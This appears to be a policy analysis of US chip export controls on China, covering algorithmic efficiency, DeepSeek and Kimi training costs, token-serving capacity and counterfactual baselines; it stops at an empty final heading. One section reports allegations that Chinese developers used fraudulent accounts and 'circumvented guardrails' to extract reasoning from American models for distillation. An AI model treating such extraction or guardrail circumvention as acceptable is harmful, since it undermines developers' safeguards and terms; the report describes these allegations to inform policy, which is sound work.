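Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines an efficiency gain as the factor by which better algorithms or data reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calls the same ratio the "compute-equivalent gain". If an older method takes three times as much compute as a newer one to train an equally good model, the gain is 3, and a developer that switches needs 10 chips to train a model that used to take 30.

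Suppose an American developer has 100 units of compute, a Chinese developer has 10, and both start with the same methods.

| Case | American effective compute | Chinese effective compute | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Both become three times as efficient | 300 | 30 | 10 |
| Only the Chinese developer becomes three times as efficient | 100 | 30 | 3.3 |
| Only the Chinese developer becomes ten times as efficient | 100 | 100 | 1 |

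A gain of any size leaves the ratio at ten if both sides share it. The Chinese developer catches up only if it keeps a gain to itself, or if extra compute stops helping beyond some point. For example, if ability stopped rising above 250 units, three shared triplings would give the developers 2,700 and 270 units, and their models would be equally good. Single benchmarks have a ceiling at 100%, but AI ability in general shows no sign of one yet, since American models have kept setting records on Epoch's index.

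*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, 2023) describes two effects of greater efficiency. The access effect lets more developers train a model of a given ability, and the performance effect lets each developer train a better model with the compute it already has. The developers with the most compute therefore tend to reach new abilities first, and the others reach them later. In the example, two shared triplings of efficiency give the Chinese developer 90 units, almost what the American had at the start, but by then the American has 900.

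On this argument, efficiency gains do little harm to a policy that aims to maintain a lead, but they are a much bigger problem for a policy meant to keep a particular ability, such as building cyberattacks, from the Chinese military. The compute needed for that ability keeps falling, so a fixed stock of chips will eventually be enough, and controls can only delay when the military gets it.

### What DeepSeek's V3 and R1 cost

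In December 2024 DeepSeek estimated that training V3 cost $5.6 million. This covers renting 2,048 H800 chips for the final run, about 2.8 million chip-hours at an assumed $2 each. DeepSeek stated in its technical report that the figure excludes earlier research and trial runs. If the final run used between 9.6% and 22.6% of DeepSeek's R&D compute, which is Denain and Wu's range, the compute to develop V3 cost about $25 million to $58 million, which is still cheap.

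The H800's slow links to other chips were a problem for V3 because the experts (groups of parameters) that each token uses may sit on different chips. DeepSeek kept chips calculating on one batch of data while they exchanged another. It limited each token to experts on at most four machines, and it set aside some of each chip's processing units to manage the traffic. It also did much of the arithmetic on 8-bit numbers, which saves time and memory. Its best-known invention, multi-head latent attention, saves memory by compressing the data that a model keeps about earlier tokens, but memory was not the H800's weak point.

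A developer with H100s gains less from better communication between chips, because its chips spend less time waiting for data. DeepSeek's techniques mainly made up for a limit imposed by the 2022 rule and gave it little advantage over companies that never faced that limit. The 8-bit arithmetic helps on any chip that supports it, but DeepSeek published its methods, and Epoch AI points out that developers with plenty of compute can copy from those with little, especially when the models are open.

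R1 is better evidence for substitution. DeepSeek made it by training V3 further with reinforcement learning, and later said this extra stage cost $294,000. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total. It puts OpenAI's o1 at 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but calls this a speculative guess that assumes OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used little compute for post-training. If the guess is right, DeepSeek came within about 3 points of o1 on Epoch's index with a tenth of the compute.

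However, OpenAI had released a preview of o1 four months before R1, so DeepSeek knew that reasoning models worked before it finished its own. According to Epoch AI, several other developers also followed o1 within months, some with several times less compute. Followers save the compute needed to find out which ideas fail. OpenAI also alleges that DeepSeek copied from it, which would make R1 partly a product of OpenAI's compute.

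### How fast efficiency improves

Estimates of algorithmic progress range from 3 to 60 times a year (Barnett 2026, *The Closing Window*). *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three of the lower estimates.

| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's older estimate (compute required halves every 8 months) | 2.8 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues (2025) | about 3 times |
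| Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive (2025) | about 4 times |
| Epoch AI's best guess in February 2026 | about 10 times (80% interval 2 to 50) |
| MIRI, median across ability levels | 16 times |
| MIRI, weighted mean | 60 times |

The lower estimates mostly describe pre-training, while Epoch's newer guess also covers post-training, where much of the recent progress has happened. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the US research institute MIRI, tracks the least compute any model has used so far to reach each level of ability, which is closer to what Chinese developers need. This method fits trend lines to only a handful of models, and Epoch AI warns that similar exercises have produced absurd rates such as 30,000 times a year. Models tuned to do well on benchmarks also make progress look faster than it is.

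Even so, these rates help estimate the lag a compute gap should cause. If a follower has 1/r of the leader's compute, and both sides' effective compute grows by a factor g each year, the follower reaches the leader's present level after log r / log g years. The table assumes that both sides' training compute grows fivefold a year, which is Epoch's trend for leading models. With a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency as well, g is 50.

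| Yearly gain in efficiency | Lag if the follower has a tenth of the compute | Lag if it has a fiftieth |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 10 months | 17 months |
| 10 times | 7 months | 12 months |
| 60 times | 5 months | 8 months |

The middle figure for a tenfold gap, seven months, equals the average Chinese lag on Epoch's index since 2023. We would expect a lag of that length if efficiency gains were fully shared and chips still determined who was ahead, so it is not evidence that Chinese developers have found a substitute for chips.

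K3 did better than the table predicts. At the middle rate, a five-month lag corresponds to a fivefold gap in effective compute, but K3's training run was 16 to 50 times smaller than Grok 4's. To explain the difference, Moonshot would have needed a 3- to 10-fold advantage from better methods, distillation or undisclosed compute, or a 1.5- to 5-fold advantage at the table's highest rate. Both estimates are probably too high, because Epoch AI suspects that Grok 4 used its compute inefficiently.

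### Whether Chinese developers lead in efficiency

In April 2026 Epoch AI argued that Chinese developers were more likely to trail than to lead in new methods. Testing whether an idea works on a large model takes compute, and the companies with the most compute also pay best. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. The Transformer (the design behind nearly all language models), scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI. A shortage of compute can push researchers to take risks on ideas that save it, and DeepSeek has produced some that are widely used, but Epoch did not expect this to outweigh a tenfold gap in compute.

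In Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that Chinese developers are now far more efficient with money, since they have raised a tiny fraction of the capital their American rivals have. He also offers explanations that have little to do with better algorithms: Chinese researchers earn less, their companies had fewer users to serve and so could put more of their chips into training, and catching up costs less than inventing.

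Moonshot's own figures are not evidence that it improves faster than the rest of the industry. It claims that K3 is 2.5 times as efficient as K2, which came out a year earlier. That gain is slightly below the lowest estimate in the table of yearly gains, although Moonshot may define efficiency more narrowly. One of the techniques behind the gain, Kimi Delta Attention, is similar to a method that researchers introduced in late 2024. Versions of that method have since appeared in Alibaba's models and in American ones, including Nvidia's. Gains that spread this fast are close to the shared case, in which the ratio does not change.

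Some efficiency gains even favour the side with more chips. In experiments described by Epoch AI, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. If two developers whose runs differ by a factor of 30 both adopt such a method, the gap in their effective compute grows to a factor of about 120. These experiments were billions of times smaller than today's training runs, so the pattern may not hold at the frontier.

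Developers also need compute to discover better methods. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models progress in the length of tasks that AI can complete and concludes that halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of task length. If so, the controls slow China's algorithmic progress as well as its training runs, unless Chinese developers can borrow what others discover. The conclusion depends on a theoretical model because compute has grown steadily, so researchers have had little chance to observe a slowdown.

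### What American developers and officials allege

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers, which lets a developer benefit from the compute another company used to build the stronger model. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is over companies that distill a competitor's model in violation of its terms.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected almost half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Anthropic based its attributions on network addresses, account data and, for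 some campaigns, reports from other companies.

Anthropic later reported larger numbers. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers activity up to August. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that Anthropic accused seven Chinese developers and attributed over 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot. According to ThePrint, Anthropic attributed over 151 million to Alibaba in the same months.

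Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens, or nearly 8,000 per exchange. As a rough estimate, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would yield over a trillion tokens at that rate. That is about 3.5% of what DeepSeek used to pre-train V4-Pro, but almost 300 times the 4 billion or so that are enough to distil R1 into a smaller model. Some of the traffic may not have been distillation, since Chinese engineers also use Claude to write code.

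The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party collected similar allegations in a 2026 report. OpenAI told the committee that DeepSeek employees had "circumvented guardrails" to obtain reasoning from its models, and that R1's reasoning and phrasing resembled those of OpenAI's models. Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts to extract reasoning from Gemini, though it did not attribute all such attacks to China. These allegations add little independent evidence, because the report repeats what the companies told the committee or published themselves.

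The committee's findings about resellers are more useful. Chinese companies called relays sell access to American models that the developers do not offer in China. One of them, Chatfire, supplies more than 70 smaller resellers and handles over $1 million of usage a day. Another, CloseAI, advertises "model distillation training" and counts Alibaba and Tencent among its customers. This shows that the means of distilling American models were easy to buy, but not what any particular customer did with them.

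In September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency jointly accused Chinese developers of distilling American models at an "industrial scale" since at least late 2024. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) lists the developers as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies added that the Chinese government was probably aware of the distillation. The advisory is not a court finding, but the allegations no longer come only from companies with a commercial interest in them.

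### How the accused have answered

In February Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude, and none had responded when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. In July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation of Anthropic's Fable 5 (Chow (2026), *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). According to *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*, from the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻, Moonshot employee Randy Xia replied that Fable had come out on 1 July and Moonshot's K3 on 15 July, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days would be a world record.

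Xia's argument rules out less than it seems to. Anthropic first released Fable 5 on 9 June, about five weeks before K3. Five weeks is too short for a pre-training run, which Epoch AI assumes takes about three months, but it could be long enough to collect a few billion tokens and use them in post-training. Moonshot could also have been using older Claude models for much longer. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers outside the company considered the evidence for the accusation lacking.

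After the September advisory, China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded and credited China's progress to self-reliance (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The commerce ministry also called them groundless, but described distillation as a common and neutral technique that American companies use themselves (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). That description bears on whether distillation is wrong, not on how much of it took place. DeepSeek was more specific about V3, writing in a 2025 paper on R1 that the web pages in V3's training data contained many answers from OpenAI's models. It said V3 might have learned from these indirectly, but that it had not included them on purpose.

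In September, Anthropic accused Moonshot of going beyond distillation by forwarding almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and presenting the answers as its own model's. 林 (2026), in *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑*, reports that Moonshot declined to comment and that DeepSeek, which faced a similar charge, had not replied to an inquiry outside office hours. The article distinguishes forwarding from distillation, in which the model produces its own answers. If a company forwards requests, the score its online service earns on a test could partly reflect Claude's answers. Testers avoid this problem by running the published weights on their own computers, as CAISI does with Chinese models.

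### Telling copying from independent progress

Account records can show that a company collected a rival's outputs, but not how much those outputs improved its model. Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese developers, claims that their advances depend on distillation "in significant part". Lambert thinks distillation made at most a small contribution to K3. Neither has published a test that would settle the question, such as training the same model with and without the suspect data, which only the developer could do.

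Similar phrasing is weak evidence of copying, because so much text on the web now comes from American models that a Chinese model can pick up their phrasing by accident. An American developer could plant rare, harmless patterns in the answers it gives to suspicious accounts and look for them in later Chinese models. Finding them would be good evidence of copying, but it would not show how much the copying helped.

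A model's weaknesses can be better evidence of distillation. American developers block many requests for help with hacking, so a model trained mainly on their models' outputs should be good at everyday coding and poor at cyberattacks. The Decoder points out that K3 fits this pattern, but so would a model whose developer spent less effort on hacking. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 does not fit, since it could build complete attacks on its own. Even if Z.ai, which is among the accused companies, did copy American models, it probably developed much of this ability itself or got it as a by-product of general coding skill.

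If the Chinese lag grew after American developers shut out most of the fraudulent accounts, that would also suggest copying. But the change would be hard to interpret in 2027, because the rule on remote access will be reducing the supply of chips at the same time.

### Why copying can still leave a lag

DeepSeek used R1's outputs to train smaller models based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and these models kept much more of R1's skill in mathematics than of its scientific knowledge. The version with 32 billion parameters scored 94% on MATH, a set of competition problems, against R1's 97%. On GPQA, which tests graduate-level science, it scored 62% against 72%. The smallest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 84% on MATH but only 34% on GPQA, where guessing among four answers would give 25%.

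Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can cut the compute required for broad ability several-fold, but probably not tenfold. By the formula above, a tenfold gap in compute produces a lag of seven months. A threefold saving would shorten that to about four months, and a fivefold saving to about two. Savings of that size would seriously weaken the controls without ending the American lead.

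Copying also cannot start until the original is available. Anthropic said the campaigns had targeted its public models, not Mythos, which it had released only to selected users. American developers could therefore lengthen the lag by withholding their best models, though they would lose the revenue from selling them. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle within each era of AI, such as reasoning models or agents, in which a leading developer jumps ahead and others reverse-engineer the advance and close the gap. Lambert notes that a distilled model can sometimes outperform the original, especially with additional training. But a developer that always waits for the next model to copy will usually be behind when a new ability appears.

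Anthropic's argument that the controls also limit distillation, because doing it at scale takes advanced chips, is only partly right. American developers' chips generate the answers, and training on those answers takes little compute. Training a model of K3's size once on a trillion tokens would take about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, or 2–7% of the compute for its pre-training. Chips matter more for building the large model a developer needs to make good use of the answers, and for the reinforcement learning that follows. Tighter limits on chips would therefore do less to stop copying than better control over who can use American models. The House committee suggests considering DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax for the Entity List, which would restrict their access to American technology generally.

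### The finding that would show substitution

To show that efficiency can replace chips, a Chinese developer would have to match the best American models on held-out tests, at the same date, with far less total compute and without a stronger model to copy. Each condition rules out another explanation. The dates must match because shared progress lets every developer reach older capabilities with less compute. The comparison must include total compute because a small final training run can follow a large series of experiments.

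| Chinese model | Ability | Date | Total compute | Stronger model to copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | Level of GPT-4 | 21 months after GPT-4 | Unknown | Yes |
| DeepSeek R1 | About 3 points behind o1 on Epoch's index | Six weeks after o1's full release | Unknown | Yes, o1 |
| Kimi K3 | Close on office work, far behind on cyber | About five months behind on Epoch's index | Unknown | Yes, several |
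| GLM-5.3 | Built complete attacks, like Mythos Preview | Five months after Mythos Preview | Unknown | None on general release without safeguards |

R1 came closest on timing and GLM-5.3 on independence, but nobody outside the companies knows the total compute behind any of the four models. Z.ai and MiniMax are the most likely to disclose it, because they have to publish their spending as listed companies. The case for substitution would be very strong if one of them released a model that matched the American frontier within a few weeks, in a field where no public American model was already ahead, if its accounts showed a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute, and if auditors confirmed that it owned no large cluster missing from those accounts.

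## How much AI service Chinese firms can deliver

A developer that learns to train models with less compute still needs chips to run them. It trains each model once, but every answer uses compute, so it needs more compute as it gains users. A shortage of chips may therefore show up in slow answers, usage limits and paused sign-ups before it affects a model's test scores.

Serving a model to users can quickly take more computation than training it. DeepSeek pre-trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens. Pre-training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, and answering takes about two, so processing 100 trillion tokens for users would take about as much computation as pre-training did. The pre-training would have kept about 5,000 H800s busy for 90 days. A company that processed 100 trillion tokens with V4-Pro every day would therefore need about 450,000 H800s.

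### How chips, memory and model size limit the number of users

A chip answers a user in two stages. It first processes all the prompt's tokens together, so its arithmetic speed limits how fast this stage runs. It then generates the answer one token at a time, and memory bandwidth becomes the limit because the chip has to fetch both the model's parameters and the data it stores on each user's conversation.

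Suppose a model has 50 billion parameters that take up one byte each, or 50 gigabytes (GB) in total, and each conversation takes up another 2 GB. The first three rows below are Nvidia's specifications, and the rest are calculated from them.

| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak 8-bit arithmetic (trillion operations a second) | 1,979 | 296 |
| Memory (GB) | 80 | 96 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB a second) | 3,350 | 4,000 |
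| Conversations that fit beside the model | 15 | 23 |
| Tokens a second for each user when the chip is full | 42 | 42 |
| Tokens a second for all users | about 630 | about 960 |

The H20 serves 1.5 times as many users as the H100 at the same speed, although it counts as only 0.15 H100e. With 15 users on each chip, the H20 would generate 50 tokens per second for each user and the H100 would generate 42, which is the 20% advantage that ChinaTalk and SemiAnalysis found. The H100 has far more arithmetic speed but uses only about 3% of it in this example.

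Larger models leave less memory for conversations. If the model took up 75 GB, the H20 could hold ten conversations and the H100 only two. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters alone would fill 15 H20s, even at half a byte each.

The H20 processes prompts much more slowly than the H100. At peak arithmetic speed, a 20,000-token prompt would take the H100 one second and the H20 almost seven. This matters more as people switch from chatbots to agents, which repeatedly retrieve information, read context and call tools, as TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) describes. Servers can reuse some earlier work on long prompts, but the H20's advantage still shrinks. ChinaTalk calls the chip "arguably more powerful" than the H100 for inference, which is fair for chat but doubtful for agents. The earlier estimate that China's legal H20s could do the inference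 work of 1.8 million H100s is therefore closer to an upper limit than a best guess.

A company short of chips can also serve more users on each one, which slows its answers. In the example, an H20 would generate 67 tokens a second for each of five users, but only 42 for each of 23 users. Slow answers can therefore be an unannounced form of rationing, and a low price is weaker evidence that the company has enough chips if the service is slow.

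### Daily token counts

China's National Data Administration publishes a national count of the tokens that AI models process. TechNode (2025) reported its figures for early 2024 and June 2025, and the Fujian provincial government (2026) gives those for December 2025 and March 2026. The best American series comes from Google, which publishes monthly totals for all its products. *I/O 2026* (Pichai, 2026) gives the totals for May 2024 and May 2026, and The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* gives the two from 2025. The table converts Google's totals to daily averages.

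| Date | China (trillion tokens a day) | Google (trillion tokens a day) |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2024 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| June 2025 | over 30 | 33 |
| Late 2025 | 100 (December) | 42 (October) |
| Spring 2026 | 140 (March) | 103 (May) |
| June 2026 | over 500 | no figure |

In early 2024, all of China processed only a third as many tokens as Google. The two were about level in June 2025. China then processed 2.4 times as many as Google in late 2025 and 1.4 times as many in spring 2026, although the months compared do not match exactly. Google's count excludes OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, which would add a great deal to the American total, so the United States as a whole was probably still well ahead.

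If the June figure is right, however, Chinese firms processed more than half the American total that month, unless American firms together handled over eight times as much as Google. This assumes that Google's count kept growing sevenfold a year, which would have brought it to about 120 trillion a day in June. Half the American total was the illustrative threshold for deployment by the end of 2027, so Chinese firms may already have met the volume part of that test. The other part requires their models to be of similar quality.

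There are reasons to doubt the June figure. It implies that Chinese use grew 3.6-fold in three months, after growing 1.4-fold in the previous three. TechNode took it from the Chinese site IT Home. A Tencent executive gave the same number for July (EconoTimes, *Tencent Executive Links China’s 500 Trillion Daily Token Calls to AI Growth*, 2026), but both numbers may come from one source. A report presented at an official internet conference in November still used the March figure of 140 trillion (*Libro azul de Wuzhen*, 2026).

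The March figure also does not fit well with a report by CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, that ByteDance's Doubao alone had passed 120 trillion tokens a day that month. This would leave at most about 20 trillion of the national total for Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek and everyone else, which is hard to believe. The national count probably leaves out some use, or the two counts define a token call differently.

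Chip supply is another check on the June figure. At 25% utilisation, processing 500 trillion tokens a day would take about 2.3 million H100s if every token went through a model the size of V4-Pro, or about 600,000 with one the size of V4-Flash. ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese firms had the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s for all purposes at the end of 2025. So the June figure is possible only if small models processed most of the tokens or servers reused results for a lot of text they had already processed.

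### What a token is worth

A token count measures how much text models process, not how useful the text is. The Decoder made this objection to Google's totals, and it applies equally to China's. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2026) attributes the growth in China's token use to agents, which use far more tokens than a chatbot listing ways to get from Beijing to Shanghai. An industry analyst quoted in *Libro azul de Wuzhen* points out that an AI-generated short drama can also take many more tokens than an article.

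The same article reports that over 700 million people in China were using generative AI at the end of June. If they accounted for all 500 trillion daily tokens, each would use about 700,000, or several novels' worth of text, so most of the traffic must come from software. Bilibili, a Chinese video site, for example, uses models to label data, place advertisements and answer customers (Wang and Ma (2026), in *Tokens join China's Double 11 for first time*).

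A weaker model can raise the token count, because it may need more attempts or longer reasoning to finish the same task. K3, for instance, reasons less efficiently than American models. Analysts would learn more from the number of tasks users complete, but few companies publish it.

### Closed sign-ups, usage limits and discounts

Moonshot stopped selling new subscriptions to K3 in July 2026, within days of launching it. "Our GPUs are feeling it," the company wrote (Shen, 2026, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*). Many users also found K3 noticeably slower than the best American models. The halt applied to consumer plans (Liu and Zhang, 2026, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 suspends new subscriptions*). Moonshot promised to reserve its compute for existing subscribers and to accept new ones as it added capacity.

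Other Chinese developers had run into similar trouble. After Z.ai (then usually called Zhipu) released GLM-4.7 in December 2025, it had to cap new sign-ups for its coding service at 20% of their previous daily level, according to an Asia Society commentary that argues for keeping the controls tight. The commentary also cites DeepSeek's frequent service problems.

These cases could have several causes. In AsiaOne's *China's new AI model halts new subscriptions as demand swamps capacity* (2026), an analyst at the research firm Omdia said that Moonshot did not have enough chips for the surge, but thought the main reason was probably its failure to foresee K3's popularity. American developers have made the same mistake without any export controls. OpenAI stopped selling new ChatGPT Plus subscriptions for about four weeks in late 2023, and Anthropic added weekly limits to its Claude subscriptions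 in August 2025. A sudden halt after a popular launch is therefore weak evidence that the controls caused a shortage. The length and frequency of halts matter more, because an American company can order more of the best chips and a Chinese one often can't.

Lack of money is another possible cause. Kyle Chan (2026) of the Brookings Institution told a House committee that Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. Alibaba's plan comes to about $18 billion a year, roughly a tenth of what Google expected to spend in 2026. But a company that can't buy the chips it wants has less reason to budget for them, so low spending may be partly an effect of the controls.

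Moonshot could help show whether the limits on K3 came from a lack of money or a lack of chips. It raised money at a valuation of $35 billion after K3's launch, according to *China's AI Race*, a blog post by Interos, which sells supply-chain risk software. If money had been the problem, the limits should have eased once Moonshot could pay for more servers. Limits that lasted for months after the funding would point to a shortage of chips.

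Prices are less consistent with a severe shortage. During the Double 11 shopping festival in November 2026, Zhipu, MiniMax and DeepSeek sold tokens at discounts of up to 50% on selected products, as Wang and Ma report. A company whose servers are full would normally have no reason to cut prices, though it might do so to win customers from rivals or to sell tokens for use later, when it has more capacity. Many local governments also give small businesses token vouchers and loans, according to Xinhua's *생산·유통·응용까지...작은 토큰으로 여는 거대한 AI 생태계* (2026), so the prices some customers pay understate the cost. The discounts also came a week before the new rule on renting chips abroad, and a price rise in early 2027 would suggest that the rule had reduced supply.

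Chinese data centres also seem busier than suggested by earlier reports that up to 80% of AI chips were idle. The utilisation of the country's computing facilities was 71.4% at the end of June 2026, according to official figures (Xinhua's *1일 평균 사용량 140조 개 이상...中 토큰 경제, 新 성장 동력으로 부상* (2026)). This figure covers computing facilities in general, so it is not directly comparable with the earlier reports about AI chips.

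### Chinese models on other companies' chips

The popularity of Chinese models among developers abroad is weak evidence of how much compute China has. When an American company downloads an open-weight Chinese model and runs it on its own servers, the Chinese developer supplies none of the chips. Kyle Chan notes, for example, that Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. Wang Weiming, the chief engineer of China's industry ministry, put total downloads of Chinese open models at over 10 billion.

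The most quoted figures come from the OpenRouter marketplace, where Chinese models first passed American ones in token usage in March 2026 (Yang, *How China overtook the US in AI token usage*). EconoTimes' *China's AI Models Record 165.94 Trillion Token Calls as Global Volume Rises* (2026) reports 165.94 trillion tokens for Chinese models and 13.94 trillion for American ones in the last full week of November, the 31st week in a row that Chinese models led. The part of the article that gives these totals does not name OpenRouter, but the run of weeks matches the one Xinhua reported for the site in July.

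The 12 to 1 ratio is unreliable. It was about 6 to 1 a week earlier, and a change that fast seems more likely to come from a promotion or a few big customers than from a shift in what developers prefer. The site also handles a small part of the market. American models processed about 2 trillion tokens a day on it, while Google's developer services alone processed about 27 trillion a day in May.

Chinese developers may even be releasing open weights because they are short of chips. A developer with few chips can win users around the world by letting other companies pay for the inference, although it gives up most of the revenue. Heavy foreign use of Chinese models is therefore about equally likely whether the controls are working or failing. It matters more for another American aim, spreading American technology, because these users are choosing Chinese models even when they run them on Nvidia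 chips.

### Chinese data centres and chips abroad

A country with plenty of AI chips could sell them abroad or use them to build data centres there. In 2025 Chris Miller found only one such plan, which the Malaysian government retracted. Kyle Chan reports that Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent have since been expanding their AI cloud services abroad, mainly in emerging markets, but he gives no figures for chips.

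Chinese local governments want to expand AI services abroad. Xinhua reported in December 2026 that Beijing was offering Belt and Road countries packages of open models, agents, development tools and computing services. Guangdong province is exploring an arrangement in which data stays within its own borders and only inference results cross them. These are still only plans and offers, and a Chinese cloud company may fill a foreign data centre with Nvidia chips. ByteDance's use of the Oracle cluster in Johor is also not evidence of Chinese supply, because the chips are American.

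Exports of Huawei chips would be much better evidence. While Chinese buyers wait over a year for some chips, each one sold abroad leaves one fewer at home. A few thousand could be a diplomatic gesture, but sales of 100,000 a year (an illustrative number) would suggest that the domestic shortage had eased. According to the Asia Society commentary, however, selling H200s to China would free Huawei's chips for export. If that happened, the exports would partly reflect American licences rather than Chinese production.

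### What would count against the controls

If the aim is a large American lead, the controls would be failing if a Chinese company served a model as good as the best American ones to a similar number of users, at a similar price and speed, from chips in China. All of these conditions matter because a company can keep prices low by crowding its servers, or keep its service fast by turning users away. It can avoid both problems by renting chips in Malaysia, which would show a gap in the controls but not that China could manage without foreign data centres.

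Independent testers could check most of this by timing the answers of two models of similar ability at peak hours and recording prices and limits for several months. They would have to use the developer's own service, because an American company that hosts K3 may run it on better chips. The location of the chips is harder to check, though Chinese companies should have more trouble renting large clusters abroad after 17 February 2027. If Moonshot or Z.ai launched a leading model after that date, kept sign-ups open and delivered answers as fast as its American rivals, that would be strong evidence that the controls had failed. If it did so on Huawei chips, the aim of keeping China dependent on American technology would have failed as well.

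The volume of service hardly matters to the export controls' military aim. At one byte per parameter, V4-Pro would fit in the memory of 24 H20s with room for about 350 conversations of 2 GB each, so China's armed forces could run a strong model even if the public had to wait for subscriptions.

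## Studies of what would have happened without the controls

Chip counts, test scores and token totals show what Chinese developers have done under the controls. To judge the controls, an analyst must also estimate what those developers would have done without them, which nobody can observe. Researchers do this either by adjusting current figures or by comparing firms affected by a rule with similar firms that were not. The best-designed studies compare firms, but they cover manufacturers and their suppliers, not the companies that train leading AI models.

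### Four baselines

Researchers can compare the controls with no controls at all, the October 2022 rules without later revisions, the same rules with full enforcement, or the looser sales policy of 2026. The controls can look successful against one baseline and unsuccessful against another.

A world with no controls is the hardest to estimate. Chris Miller, writing for AI Frontiers, starts in 2019, when SMIC would have received its first extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine, which prints the finest circuits, if the Dutch government had not blocked the sale under American pressure. Miller thinks SMIC would have bought many more and Western companies would have invested less in advanced factories, expecting SMIC to drive down their profits. This scenario is plausible, but it changes so many companies' decisions over so many years that nobody can reliably quantify the result.

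It is easier to estimate what would have happened if the 2022 rules had stayed in place. They allowed Nvidia's H800, which does arithmetic as fast as the H100. After BIS restricted that chip in 2023, Chinese firms bought about 1.5 million H20s, which together provide only about 224,000 H100e. If they had bought 1.5 million H800s instead, ChinaTalk's estimate of Chinese compute at the end of 2025 would rise from 2.8 million H100e to about 4.1 million. The H800 cost more than the H20, so they might have bought only half as many, which would put the estimate at 3.4 million H100e.

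To estimate the total under full enforcement, the calculation subtracts what arrived illegally. Subtracting the 452,000 H100e that ChinaTalk counts as smuggled lowers the total to 2.4 million. Subtracting all Huawei chips lowers it to 1.7 million, but this assumes TSMC made every die in them, and SemiAnalysis counts some from SMIC as well.

| Baseline | Chinese compute, end of 2025 (H100e) | American compute for each unit of Chinese compute |
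|---|---|---|
| 2022 rules left unrevised | 3.4 to 4.1 million | 3.4 to 4.2 |
| What happened | 2.8 million | 4.9 |
| Same rules fully enforced | 1.7 to 2.4 million | 5.9 to 8.3 |

By these figures, the controls worked better than the unrevised rules would have and worse than fully enforced ones. People may therefore agree on how many chips China obtained but disagree about whether the controls are failing, because they compare them with different alternatives. The true differences are probably smaller than those in the table, because buyers switch between sources. Chinese firms would have smuggled and rented less if they could have bought H800s legally, and they would have rented more if they had been unable to smuggle.

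*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) calculates that the looser policy of 2026 cut the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) projects national totals. If no chips were exported or smuggled to China, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much compute as China from chips made in 2026, but with unlimited H200 sales it would get only 1.2 to 6.7 times as much. The ranges are wide partly because nobody knew how much American developers would use the 4-bit arithmetic that newer Nvidia chips support.

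The United States allowed only limited sales, and China let in few of those chips. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that deliveries were still negligible in July 2026, although more Chinese buyers had licences. A month later, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that each company's American licence was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. For the ten approved companies, that would be up to a million chips, the same as the maximum that IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated for the rule. If all of them had arrived, Chinese firms might have ended 2026 with up to a fifth more compute.

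### Why a steady lag proves so little

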